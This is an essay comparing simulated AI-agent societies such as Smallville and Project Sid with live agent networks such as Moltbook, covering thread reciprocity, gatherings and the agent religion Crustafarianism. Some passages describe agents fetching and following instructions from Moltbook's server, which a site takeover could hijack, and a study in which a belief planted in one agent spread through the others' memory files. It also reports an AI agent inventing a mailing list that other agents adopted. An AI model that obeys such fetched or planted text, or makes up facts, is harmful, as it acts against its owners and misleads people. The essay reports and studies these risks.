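# Did simulated societies of AI agents foresee how real agent-only networks behave?

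## The simulations, the live networks and how to score foresight

In a simulated society of AI agents, researchers record how language-model programs behave and interact in a closed computer environment. The best-known examples date from 2022 to 2024 and include a small town, groups of villages in the video game Minecraft and several imitation social media sites. The researchers reported that the agents spread news, took up occupations, obeyed laws and passed on a religion. Public websites where only agents are supposed to post have existed since April 2023, when Chirper.ai opened. Moltbook followed in January 2026 and became far better known. Researchers have since measured behaviour on both sites, so the simulation results can now be compared with what agents did after thousands of unconnected people had set them up in public.

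In this literature, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Software gives the model a description of its surroundings, the model picks an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result. The loop then repeats without a human prompt for each step. This software, called the scaffold, also supplies memory, planning, instructions and tools, and it matters a good deal to social behaviour. In one experiment from *Project Sid* (2024), a technical report by Altera on agents in Minecraft, an agent could follow another character's shift from affection to annoyance and back, but it lost that ability when the researchers removed the scaffold's social awareness modules. Rerunning an experiment without one component to see what it contributed is called an ablation.

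### The sandboxed simulations

In a sandboxed simulation, the researchers choose the agents, their personas, the rules and the running time. For *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built Smallville, a cartoon town like those in the computer game The Sims, and ran 25 agents in it for two days of game time. They described each agent's occupation and relationships in a paragraph, which the software split into the agent's first memories. One agent, for example, runs a pharmacy, loves his family and has known the old couple next door for a few years.

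Smallville's scaffold centres on a database, the memory stream, which records everything an agent perceives. The whole record was too long for the model (gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT) to read at every step, so a retrieval function picks out the entries that bear on the present moment. It rates each memory on three scales, stretches each scale to run from 0 to 1, and adds them with equal weight:

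score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by half a per cent for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is the model's rating of the event, from 1 for brushing one's teeth to 10 for a break-up. Relevance is the similarity between numerical representations of the memory and of the current situation. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the software takes the agent's last 100 memories and prompts the model for the three most salient questions those memories could answer. It then retrieves material on each question and stores the model's conclusions as new memories, which Park and colleagues call reflections. When an agent runs into an acquaintance, this system supplies its memory of their earlier meeting. Sam met Latoya in the park, where she mentioned a photography project,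 and when they met again he asked how it was going.

Users could steer the town while it ran. An agent was more likely to treat a sentence as an order if the user typed it as the agent's "inner voice". For example, when a user told the pharmacist in this way that he was going to run for office against Sam, the pharmacist entered the race and told his wife and son.

*Project Sid* moved the idea into Minecraft, where agents can mine, craft, build and chat, and gave them a more elaborate scaffold. Each agent runs about ten modules at the same time, including memory, goal generation, social awareness and talking. A central controller receives a filtered summary of their output, makes one decision and sends it back to the modules. In the report's invented example of what can go wrong without this controller, an agent answers "Sure thing!" to a request for a pickaxe while its action module sends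 it off exploring, and the agent that asked then tries to mine with a pickaxe it does not have. The filter also let the designers control what information reaches the controller. They noted that they could make agents highly sociable by ensuring that social information always got through, so the sociability these agents later showed may partly reflect how the filter was set.

The report's abstract gives a range of 10 to more than 1,000 agents. The experiments on roles, laws and religion used roughly 30 to 500. In one run, 50 agents with distinct personalities spent more than four hours (12 Minecraft days) together.

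In the mock social media of 2022 to 2024, agents playing human users read posts and wrote replies, with no map or objects. These were the largest simulations by number of agents. *Project Sid* cites simulated networks of up to 18,000 personas, though it describes the settings as restricted. *OASIS*, a simulator that Yang and colleagues published in November 2024, ran imitations of X and Reddit with up to one million agents. Many multi-agent systems of the time made the agents act in turns or fixed in advance who could talk to whom.

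### The live networks

A live network is a public platform where many different people have set up agents and supposedly only agents post. An agent's owner is the person who sets it up, writes its persona and can prompt it at any time. Chirper.ai worked this way from the start, with agents posting as the personas their owners supplied.

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It looks much like Reddit, with posts, threaded comments, votes and topic communities called submolts. Humans may read but not post. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released, under another name, in November 2025. Owners run OpenClaw on their own computers and give it instructions through messaging apps, and it can work with their email, calendar and files.

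*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how an agent joins. The owner sends the agent a link to skill.md, a text file on Moltbook's server. The file contains commands for downloading several more files, registering an account, reading posts, commenting and creating submolts. After registering, the agent sends its owner a link, and the owner claims the account by posting a verification message on X. From then on, what the agent does on the site depends mostly on three kinds of text.

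The persona file, SOUL.md, sits on the owner's machine. OpenClaw's guidance reserves this file for voice, stance and style, and keeps operating rules in a separate one. Owners can rewrite the persona entirely, but the default *SOUL.md template* opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." and instructs the agent to have opinions and to disagree. Many of the agents that muse about their own identity on Moltbook may have started from that template.

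Another is the checklist for the heartbeat, the timer that wakes the agent. According to OpenClaw's documentation from the spring of 2026, the timer fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. It sends the model a standing prompt to read the checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, and follow it strictly. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the software discards. Owners can change the interval, confine the heartbeat to certain hours or switch it off. They can also run each heartbeat in a fresh session with no conversation history, which cuts the text the model must process from about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) to between 2,000 and 5,000. An agent run this way visits Moltbook without its earlier conversations in view, roughly the reverse of Smallville's arrangement.

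The heartbeat connects the agent to the instruction files, which agents fetch from Moltbook's own server and follow. The version of skill.md that Willison read has the agent add an entry to its checklist: if at least four hours have passed since the last visit, fetch heartbeat.md from Moltbook and follow it. Willison pointed out that anyone who took over the site could send new instructions to every agent that fetched them. The site's operators can also change the routine of a large part of the network with a single edit. Moltbook's *skill_book.md*, a copy of the joining file, also lists a rules.md among the files. A later copy, ClawHub's *AyliFox Agent*, shortens the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes.

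OpenClaw has since dropped the heartbeat as a separate feature but kept the practice under another name. Its *Heartbeat migration*, in a version from late November 2026, explains how existing timers become ordinary scheduled jobs. A new installation gets one such job, a "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes.

Moltbook grew very fast and then almost stopped. Its front page showed 32,912 agents on 30 January, two days after the launch. By 5 February the site claimed more than 1.6 million, Fortune (2026) reported, although researchers at the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 owners behind them. Meta bought the platform on 10 March for an undisclosed sum and moved its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. The site's counter showed 2.90 million registered agents on 6 June and, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica* (2026), 2.92 million on 1 October. Only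 214,000 of these, or 7.3 per cent, had a verified link to a human. Neither figure measures how many agents take part. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, written with Giordano De Marzo and Andres Marin, Garcia (2026) counted about 185,000 active agents, which had produced over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. The site was still running in November, when Charles and Gherman (2026) wrote about it in *Quand les réseaux sociaux n’ont même plus besoin de nous*.

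Any measurement taken on Moltbook may count posts by people as posts by agents. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune in February that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person posing as one had written a given post. Moltbook added a puzzle that month to keep humans out, but Exame notes that a person can set up a program that has a model solve the puzzle and then posts whatever the person likes. Exame also found that the site's subject matter shifted markedly from June onwards, so a finding about Moltbook needs a date.

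| System | Agents | Running time | Who writes the personas | Agents speak as | What agents can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | 25 | Two game days | The researchers | Townspeople | Walk about, use objects, plan their days, talk to agents nearby |
| *Project Sid* | About 30 to 500 in the social experiments | Hours; over four in one run | The researchers | Minecraft villagers | Gather, craft, build, chat |
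| Mock social media | Up to one million (*OASIS*); many far smaller | As long as the researchers choose | The researchers, or a model they prompt | Human users | Post and reply |
| Chirper.ai | Open to sign-ups | From April 2023 | Owners | Whatever character the owner chose | Post and reply |
| Moltbook | 2.92 million registered, 214,000 verified (October 2026) | From 28 January 2026 | Owners, often starting from a default file | Mostly AI assistants | Post, comment, vote, found submolts; off the site, whatever the owner's computer allows |

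### What the simulations were for

Hardly anyone built these simulations to forecast how a network of agents would behave. Park and colleagues wanted "believable proxies of human behavior" to serve as game characters, rehearse difficult conversations and try out social platforms meant for people. They compared their agents to animated Disney characters and added that believable conduct did not imply genuine agency. *Project Sid* did study agents as agents. It argued that AI systems will have to live alongside humans, so researchers should test whether groups of them can sustain specialised work, government and culture. But it measured them against human history and made no claim about what agents would do on a website of their own. It would be unfair to fault either project for failing to make a forecast it never attempted. Still, it is of some practical interest which of the behaviours they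 reported also appeared on the live networks, since a sandbox is much cheaper and safer to watch than a public site with a couple of hundred thousand active agents.

The work closest to forecasting is *Social Simulacra* (2022), which Park published with several of the same colleagues a year before Smallville. It was meant to help designers of online communities, who can test a new forum with a dozen volunteers but tend to see trolling, factions and rule-bending only once it has thousands of members. The designer describes the community's purpose, its rules and a few typical members. A language model expands those few into a large population of short persona descriptions and then, through a chain of further prompts, writes the posts and replies those personas might produce, including hostile ones. The designer reads the result, changes a rule and generates the community again. The designer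 can also insert a moderator's remark and see how a thread might have gone.

The researchers evaluated the method in two ways. They showed people generated conversations alongside real ones, and the readers often could not tell which was which. They also gave the tool to designers of social software, who used what they saw to revise their designs. Both results are encouraging, but neither shows that the problems in a generated community later appeared in the real one, because a plausible thread may never happen. The method also lacked most features of an agent. Park and colleagues wrote that the work before Smallville mostly generated behaviour, such as a troll's reply to a given post, from the immediate situation alone, with no memory of past experience. *Social Simulacra* simulated communities of people and does not cover communities whose members are programs with owners.

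In early 2026, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong asked whether anyone had predicted Moltbook, in a post titled *Predictions of moltbook, crustafarians, and SOUL.md*. (Crustafarianism is the lobster-themed religion that spread among Moltbook's agents.) The user wanted papers, prediction markets or scenario writing, and the replies offered related work but no exact match. One pointed to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 survey by Hammond and colleagues that deals with coordination among agents. Another named *Virtual Agent Economies*, a 2025 paper by Tomasev and colleagues on markets in which agents trade, as the closest thing its author had seen. A respondent agreed that this paper was on topic but said it lacked the social network and the church, both of which were central to the question.

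The oddest candidate was "Lobsters", a 2001 short story by Charles Stross about a man whose software agents filter large amounts of news for him, and about uploaded lobsters that want to defect. The commenter who proposed it had not been surprised by Moltbook and asked the chatbot Claude to find a text that would explain why. There is so much science fiction that a search was likely to turn up something with lobsters in it.

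Given how little the events astonished people, the same commenter was surprised that no written prediction matched them better. Another participant, who had followed the field for about four months, said that most of the academic systems were either small and contrived or large and confined to economic settings. Nobody mentioned Smallville or *Project Sid* in the replies. A forum thread is not a systematic search, and someone may still find a document from 2023 that describes everything that happened. Still, the request went to readers who collect AI predictions as a hobby, and none of them produced a match.

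### Four verdicts

There is no written forecast to grade, so the simulations have to be compared with the live networks one pattern at a time. Each pattern gets one of four verdicts, based on whether the live networks later showed the same thing and where the simulated version came from.

- Anticipated: the simulation produced the pattern unaided. A mock network in which a few accounts came to attract most of the attention, though nobody had programmed it, would have anticipated the same imbalance on Moltbook.
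- Planted: the simulation showed the pattern only because researchers put it in. The idea of holding a Valentine's Day party in Smallville came from the researchers, who gave it to one agent at the start.
- Contradicted: the simulation reported the opposite. If agents on a live network seldom return to one another, that contradicts Sam's second conversation with Latoya.
- Not modelled: the simulation could not have shown the pattern. Nobody in Smallville had an owner with a cryptocurrency to advertise.

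Each verdict applies to a pattern, so one episode can receive more than one verdict. The researchers planted the idea of the party, for example, but did not script the invitations that followed. Anticipated and planted patterns can also be hard to tell apart, because personas, rules and scaffolds all reflect their makers' expectations. When an agent's designers routed social information straight to its decision-making, that design partly explains why the agent became talkative.

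Even a clear score of "anticipated" is weaker evidence of foresight than a forecast, because whoever assigns it already knows what happened. With dozens of simulation results and dozens of measurements from live networks to compare, some will match by luck. If someone compares 20 patterns, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of a lucky match, the chance of at least one such match is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Vague wording also makes a match more likely. "Agents form communities" fits almost any outcome, whereas a 2024 prediction that agents on a public forum would found a religion in its first week would have ruled out most other outcomes.

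Some matches would also have occurred whether or not the simulation had captured anything about agents. The strength of a match as evidence depends on how much more probable it is if the simulation works as a model of agent networks than if it does not. Garcia found heavy-tailed distributions of activity on Moltbook, meaning that a few members account for a very large share of the total. Human online communities show the same pattern, so someone familiar with them could have predicted it without a simulation. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore close to one, and predicting the pattern is little evidence that a simulation works. A match is stronger evidence when the behavior differs from what humans do, but even then it may have another explanation. The models in the simulations and those on the live networks learned from much of the same text, and may share quirks that do not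 arise from social interaction.

When a live network shows the opposite of what a simulation reported, the cause may be a newer model. Smallville ran on gpt-3.5-turbo and *Project Sid* on GPT-4o, while one of the first Moltbook posts that Willison quoted names Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The old simulation might also give the new result if someone reran it with a current model.

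## Gatherings and conversation: Smallville's party against Moltbook's threads

Park and colleagues tested Smallville as a community by giving each of two agents, before the simulation started, a plan that no other agent knew about. Isabella Rodriguez, who works at Hobbs Cafe, intended to hold a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 p.m., and Sam Moore intended to run for mayor. The researchers then ran all 25 agents for two game days and measured how far the news spread, how many agents got to know each other and how many came to the party.

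### Two days in Smallville

News in Smallville spreads through chance meetings. The simulator shows each agent which others are within visual range, and the model's output determines whether the agent carries on with its plan or reacts. If the agent starts a conversation, the software generates an opening line from the agent's memories of the other. The other can answer, and they take turns until one ends the conversation. Both keep a record of it. For a guest to arrive, Isabella had to run into someone, recall the party and mention it, and the guest had to remember it and plan to be at the cafe at the right time.

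Isabella invited friends and customers to the party as she met them and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating. Maria, a regular customer, agreed to help, and that night she invited Klaus. The researchers had written Maria's crush on Klaus into her description, but not the invitation.

At the end of the two days, the researchers asked every agent whether it had known about a Valentine's Day party and whether it could name anyone standing for mayor. Because the first question mentions the party, an agent might say yes without having heard of it. The researchers therefore searched the memory of each agent that claimed to know for the conversation in which it had learned the news, and they found one in every case. The number of agents that knew about the party had risen from one to 13 (52 per cent of the town), and the number that knew about Sam's candidacy had risen from one to eight (32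 per cent).

They measured acquaintance in a similar way. At the start and again at the end, they asked each agent whether it knew of each of the others, and they counted a pair as acquainted only if both said yes. Network density is the share of all possible pairs that are acquainted. With E acquainted pairs among V agents,

density = 2E / (V(V − 1))

Among Smallville's 25 agents, network density, the share of pairs who knew each other, rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs to 222. Of the agents' 453 answers about whether they knew another agent, six had no basis in memory.

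Isabella's invitation reached twelve agents, but only five came to the party. When the researchers interviewed the other seven, three cited conflicting commitments. Rajiv, a painter, said he was too busy with an upcoming show. The remaining four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. Agents in Smallville mostly follow a schedule that the model writes for each day, so an agent can remember an invitation and express interest but still not attend.

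All these figures come from one run, which took several days and cost thousands of dollars. Park and colleagues also ran ablations, but those tested how believable individual agents were in interviews and did not rerun the town, so nobody knows whether a second run would have drawn ten guests to the Valentine's Day party or none. The agents were also unusually obliging, which makes an invitation easier to spread. Others suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party, and she rarely said no, although neither suited her character. Park and colleagues suspected that this came from instruction tuning, the training that makes a language model follow requests.

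### Threads on Moltbook

The nearest thing to a conversation on Moltbook is a thread, and there is no cafe where agents run into one another. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments made by about 120,000 agents over 40 days, ending on 9 March 2026. Almost 60 per cent of the posts received no comment. For the rest, the median wait for the first comment was 55 seconds.

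Of the threads with at least one comment, 85.6 per cent were flat, meaning that no comment received a reply. Only 0.5 per cent reached a depth of three, where an agent replies to a reply to a comment. In 91.4 per cent of commented threads, the original poster never wrote a comment. The paper describes this figure as the share of authors who never return, but it is a share of threads (474,644 out of 519,297), so an agent that abandoned 50 threads is counted 50 times.

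Two features of the data make the threads look emptier than they were. A thread with a single comment is flat by definition, and the paper does not separate these threads from longer ones. Moltbook's programming interface also returned only some of the nested comments in deep threads. The researchers later collected 7,243 heavily commented posts at full depth, but left about half a million other threads as they were. Post authors answer commenters in nested comments, so the missing comments could include replies from authors who returned to their threads.

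Zerhoudi and colleagues tested whether comments engaged with the posts they answered, using a language model trained to recognise relations between arguments. The model classified 64.6 per cent of comments as having no argumentative connection to the post, 34.2 per cent as supporting it, 1.3 per cent as rephrasing it and 0.01 per cent as disagreeing with it. The researchers interpret the 64.6 per cent as comments unconnected in content, but the measure does not show this, because a welcome to a newcomer or a joke about the post may be on topic without arguing for or against anything. The model was also trained on human debates and may misread agents. In the same paper, the researchers labelled 3.1 per cent of a filtered set of posts and comments as insults, harassment or similar abuse, so hostility was more common than the figure for disagreement implies.

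Another of its measures is word overlap, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The paper gives the average overlap between a comment and its post as 0.69 per cent in one passage and 3.2 per cent in another. Both values are low, but a short comment on a long post would score low even if it were relevant.

Smallville anticipated Moltbook in one respect: agents on Moltbook rarely disagree, much as Isabella could not turn down a suggestion. The match is weak evidence of foresight, because models trained to be agreeable would probably behave this way with or without a society around them.

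### How often agents answer each other

Reciprocity is the share of directed interactions that the receiving agent returns. Suppose agents A and B comment on each other's posts, A also comments on a post by C, and D comments on a post by A. That makes four directed links, of which only the two between A and B are returned, so reciprocity is 2/4, or 50 per cent. If A comments on B's posts a hundred times, the link still counts once.

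Zerhoudi and colleagues found 1,151,825 directed links on Moltbook, including 18,855 reciprocal pairs, and put reciprocity at 3.3 per cent. That percentage is correct if each pair counts as two links (2 × 18,855 / 1,151,825); counting each pair once would give 1.6 per cent.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026), a separate study of the site's first three and a half days, reports much higher, though still low, reciprocity of 19.7 per cent. This figure was calculated in the same way, as the share of directed links that were reciprocated. The 70,145 links join 63,246 pairs of agents, so 6,899 pairs were mutual, and these account for 13,798 of the links. Threads were also very shallow. The average comment sat at a depth of 1.07, where 1 means a direct reply to the post, and 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply.

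| Measure | Holtz | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | First 3.5 days, to 31 January 2026 | 40 days, to 9 March 2026 |
| Posts | 13,875 | 1,312,238 |
| Comments | 115,031 | 6.7 million |
| Posts with at least one comment | 94.6% | 40.4% |
| Median wait for the first comment | 24 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Deepest comment found | 5 | 47 |
| Reciprocity | 19.7% | 3.3% |

Reciprocity was lower over the longer period, even though agents had more time to return a comment. Several things could have lowered it. On 5 February, Moltbook's operators changed the heartbeat file so that agents visited every 30 minutes rather than every few hours. Posts then grew faster than comments, and the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1 per cent in the week before to 32.0 per cent in the week after. Many agents also stopped taking part. Of those that had posted or commented at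 least five times, 92.7 per cent had gone silent more than two days before the data end. The nested comments missing from the larger dataset would also lower the figure. Neither study separates these causes, so it is safer to give a range of 3 to 20 per cent, depending on the period and the crawl, than to rely on either number.

Both papers compare Moltbook with human platforms, but neither includes original human data. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite reciprocity of 30 to 60 per cent for online communities and 22 per cent for Twitter, while Holtz cites 30 to 70 per cent for some social networks. The Twitter figure should not be compared with a reply rate, because it measures how often users follow their followers back. Following back takes one click and creates a lasting link, whereas returning a comment means finding something the other party wrote and answering it.

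The comparisons of thread depth are no better. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare the typical Moltbook thread with popular Reddit threads. Holtz notes that human Reddit threads commonly reach a depth of ten or more when a conversation develops, but most threads on any forum don't. For how often posters take part in their own threads, the cited Reddit baseline is roughly 30 to 40 per cent, against 8.6 per cent on Moltbook. These figures measure the same thing, although the source cited for the baseline is a paper describing a Reddit dataset. Moltbook's agents probably did answer each other less than people do, but showing that they did so ten times less would require applying the same crawler and formula to a human forum of similar age.

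One possible reason so few authors came back to their threads is that, until about 1 March, the checklist agents fetched from Moltbook did not tell them to look for replies to their own posts. The operators then rewrote it and made answering those replies the top priority. Authors took part in 12.7 per cent of threads in the four days of data after the change, compared with 13.1 per cent before it. Zerhoudi and colleagues give two incompatible explanations for the absence of authors. In one place they attribute it to the missing step, which would make it easy to repair. In another they list it among the habits that come from the underlying model, because authors' behaviour did not change when the instructions did. Four days of data are not enough to decide between these explanations, particularly if some agents were still running an older copy of the checklist.

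### Comparing a town with a forum

Park and colleagues asked agents what and whom they knew, while the Moltbook studies counted who replied to whom. Reply counts can miss agents who know of each other, since a Moltbook agent could read another's posts every day without ever replying. Nobody has interviewed a large sample of Moltbook agents about whom they know and checked the answers against their memory files. Such interviews might show that many agents know of the site's most prominent members.

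Density also depends on the number of agents in the network. Smallville's density was 0.74 and that of Holtz's reply network was 0.002, but a Smallville resident had only 24 others to meet, while a Moltbook agent had almost 6,000. The average agent in Holtz's data had replied to about 12 others, not far below the average Smallville agent's 18 or so acquaintances. But a few agents that replied to very many others raised Holtz's average, and the median agent had replied to only one.

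Counting replies in both places would also make the comparison unfair. When an agent in Smallville starts a conversation, the software shows its neighbour the opening line and asks for a response, so measured reciprocity would probably be close to 100 per cent. Because the researchers built that exchange into the scaffold, it counts as planted. They did not script how agents followed up later, as in Sam's second conversation with Latoya, and this is the behaviour to look for on Moltbook. The reply data are direct evidence of it, because an agent interested in an earlier acquaintance would sooner or later answer one of its posts or comments. By that test, agents on Moltbook seldom kept up an acquaintance, whatever they might have said in an interview.

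### Agents with a shared goal

AI Village is a project in which a small group of agents works towards a common goal while anyone can watch. It falls between a sandbox and a live network because the agents can use the open internet but one organisation, AI Digest, sets them up. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it began with four agents running two hours a day and grew to 27 running eight hours a day. Each agent has its own computer and memory, and they talk in a group chat that was open to human visitors in 2025.

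That year, four of these agents organised a gathering of real people. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the staff let the agents choose their goal, and they proposed writing a story together. The staff hinted that this was a little unambitious, and the agents then added a suggestion from Twitter, making the goal to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. On 18 June 2025, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), an AI-summarised timeline that carries a warning about inaccuracies, gives the number as about 25.

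The agents wrote the story, made slides, a website and a sign-up form, and promoted the event on Twitter. They found their host, Larissa Schiavo, through one of their tweets. During the event, the audience voted on how the plot should continue, and one of the agents rewrote a slide that was missing its text.

People did much of the remaining work. In 26 days the agents sent eight emails to venues, and their one serious negotiation ended at a price of $7,500, when they had no money. Staff eventually told them to stop looking and pick a public park. Staff also supplied someone to stream the event, and visitors in the chat taught the agents to paste links instead of typing them from memory. Schiavo recalls in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she went to the park without confirmation, bringing a laptop and a satellite internet connection. The slides reached her at 6:08 p.m., 22 minutes before she was due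 there, with a QR code that did not work.

Even so, these agents answered each other for weeks, divided up tasks and returned to unfinished work, which Moltbook's agents rarely did. They had a shared goal, a chat with few members and memories that lasted from one day to the next. Smallville's agents also had all three in some form once the party was under way, whereas Moltbook gave its agents a long feed and a checklist.

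The same closeness let a falsehood spread. The agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a mailing list of 93 people, the others recorded it in their memories, and all four spent four days looking for the file while visitors told them it had never existed. News spread the same way in Smallville, except that it was true. Park and colleagues checked that each agent had heard about the party from someone, and the mailing list would have passed that check, since the agents had heard about it from a colleague. They planted only true news, so their test could not have shown how readily a group of agents adopts an error.

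A repeat in June 2026 used newer models and gave the agents more help. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), also summarised by an AI model, reports that the agents had a week of Schiavo's time and $1,000 to spend, and that they had a venue and a sign-up page by the end of the first day. More than 70 people signed up and 15 came. During the evening, agents missed three cues or answered them late, in two cases because the agent was busy condensing its memory. Attendance is a poor measure of how well agents work together, since it depends heavily on what else people in San Francisco can do that night. The preparation is better evidence, and by this account it went much more smoothly than in 2025, when the agents' emails went unanswered for a month. This time they had an experienced organiser and a budget.

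Moltbook contradicted Smallville on lasting conversation. In 2023, Smallville suggested that agents would remember whom they had met and pick up where they left off, but this was the exception in Moltbook's first six weeks. Weak models probably don't explain the difference, because Smallville's agents ran on a much older model. What Park and colleagues found may well hold for small groups with a common setting and a working memory, and AI Village gives it some support. On gatherings, Smallville was partly right. The researchers planted the idea of a party, but the inviting and preparing that followed anticipated what agents did in San Francisco. The evidence for this is one sandbox run and two real events in which people did much of the work.

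## Religion and talk about being an AI

Park and colleagues gave one agent the idea of a party. For the religion experiment in *Project Sid*, Altera's researchers gave 20 agents an existing creed and told them to spread it. People who write about Moltbook sometimes overlook this. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an early study of the site, lists a pasta-based religion among the things that *Project Sid*'s agents developed spontaneously. The difference between an assigned religion and a spontaneous one matters here because, two days after Moltbook opened, an owner announced that an agent had founded a religion there overnight.

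### Twenty priests in Minecraft

Altera chose Pastafarianism, a parody religion whose god is the Flying Spaghetti Monster. It ran the experiment once, with 500 agents spending two and a half hours in six towns and the countryside between them. A language model wrote random personalities for all the agents except the 20 priests, who started in the town of Meadowbrook. The researchers described the priests as determined to convert as many people as possible and good at turning other people's interests into reasons to join.

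An agent counted as a "direct convert" once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an "indirect convert" once it had said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both groups grew steadily and were still growing after two hours. The area within earshot of a convert grew too, as priests and converts walked to other towns.

Agents could move up this scale but not down. One that said "Spaghetti Monster" once and never mentioned it again remained a convert, so the total could level off but never fall. A refusal such as "I have no time for your Spaghetti Monster" also counted, because it contains the keyword. The count is still useful as a measure of how far the priests' vocabulary spread, since Minecraft has no pasta and villagers had little reason to mention it before a priest did. The researchers also traced when each convert had first heard a keyword, but they had no run without priests to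 show how often agents mention spaghetti anyway. Pastafarianism was also in the training data of the model behind the agents, so a villager could talk about the doctrine after hearing only the name.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test of conversion. They put six agents to work on a shared coding project and prompted one of them to spread a cause, such as the welfare of whales. Each agent kept a memory file, and the researchers counted an agent as infected only if another model judged that its file clearly advocated the cause. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 met this test for whale welfare. In one run, they started a "cetacean acoustic preservation project" and recorded it in their memories. So recent models can adopt a planted belief, at least under favourable conditions. The researchers had refined their prompts over several generations, keeping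 those that spread best, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune.

Ideas that nobody had planted also appeared in *Project Sid*'s run. The researchers used a model to summarise the agents' goals, listed recurring themes, which they called memes, and counted keywords such as "eco", "dance" and "meditation". Agents in Woodhaven talked a lot about ecology and those in Clearwater about pranks. The themes rose and fell at different times in different towns, and rural agents produced fewer of them per head.

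These local fashions are better evidence about agents than the religion is, because the researchers did not choose them or decide where they would catch on. But each town started with only 33 agents, so two or three with a prankster's personality might explain the fashion in Clearwater, and there was no second run to check. The list also includes the planted religion, opening with the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster and pasta-themed gatherings. Most of the other 11 entries are ordinary community activities, such as talent shows, town halls and meditation circles. The last is "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", a name for agents getting stuck on one resource. None of the 11 is a new religion, although 480 agents had no creed to preach and were free to invent one.

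### Crustafarianism

On 30 January 2026, an X user called rk wrote, "my ai agent built a religion while i slept". According to the post, which Storyboard18 reproduced, rk gave the agent access to Moltbook and woke up to find 43 prophets. The agent had designed a faith called Crustafarianism, built a website for it and written its theology. Refresher, relaying a Guardian report, adds that the agent also welcomed new members, debated theology and blessed the congregation during the night.

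Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a blogger's survey of the site after its first weekend, names Memeothy, the First Prophet, as the religion's founder. The first 64 agents to join also became prophets and could add verses to the scripture. According to the radio station WJR (2026), an agent called RenBot wrote the religion's main text, the "Book of Molt". The religion has five tenets, including "memory is sacred", "the shell is mutable" and "context is consciousness".

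The tenets suit agents that start fresh sessions with only their files and their context (the text the model is given to read). The lobster imagery came from names people had chosen. OpenClaw was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and Moltbook's name continued the theme, so any agent that set out to found a religion there already had symbols to use.

Crustafarianism was far more prominent in the press than on Moltbook. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, examined 137,485 posts from the site's first nine days and found 50 submolts about religion. The Crustafarian submolt had 153 posts, about one in 900 of the total, and 51 subscribers. The religion had more prophets than that, perhaps because agents could join it through its website. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that a single agent wrote most of the posts about Crustafarianism, though some of the activity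 was organic.

It is unclear how much of this was the owner's doing. The owner described the religion as "self organizing", but an account of what an agent did overnight doesn't show what its owner had told it the evening before, or what its persona file contained. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that people were involved, because Moltbook's agents were much better at starting things than at keeping them going. Dozens of small faiths appeared and went nowhere, yet Crustafarianism and a rival called Emergence lasted. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to argue that people were behind most of the stories that made the site famous, including those about religion.

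Emergence also had a missionary, an agent called TokhyAgent that replied to hundreds of posts with invitations to join. *Project Sid*'s priests did much the same in Meadowbrook. It is not known whether TokhyAgent's owner had told it to do this.

Astral Codex Ten proposes a test of whether such a religion is more than role play. If it forbade using tools on the Sabbath, would its members obey, even while working for their owners? Adding a verse to the scripture would not pass this test, and neither would saying "Spaghetti Monster" in Minecraft. The Crustafarian website is at least an effect outside Moltbook, if the agent built it without much help.

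The verdict on religion is "planted", because the agents that preached in *Project Sid* had been told to. Other agents then picked up their words. *Project Sid* did not show agents founding a religion, which was the surprising part of the Moltbook story. But one run of two and a half hours is too little evidence to contradict that story, since a longer run might have produced a founder. If rk did suggest the idea, the simulation looks more realistic, because a person would then have planted the religion in both places.

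### A society in three to five days

Zhang and colleagues make the much larger claim that Moltbook's agents spontaneously developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days. They searched all posts and comments from 28 January to 5 February for keywords in ten categories. Keywords for governance appeared 99,952 times, for tribal identity 46,965 times and for religion 19,988 times.

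Zhang and colleagues divide the nine days into three phases, which they call tribal bonding, institution building and a stable society. In the first two days, between 47 and 67 per cent of the content mentioned identity. Talk of governance and the economy increased over the next two days. From the fifth day, governance featured in 33 per cent of the content and the economy in 37 per cent, while tribal identity fell to 14 per cent. They write that this compressed into days what had taken human societies millennia.

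As in *Project Sid*, the keywords show only that a subject came up. An agent can write about a constitution without anyone adopting or obeying it. Institutions are also easy to found on Moltbook, where any agent can create a submolt with a command from skill.md. Zhang and colleagues themselves found that 47.3 per cent of submolts died within an hour of being created.

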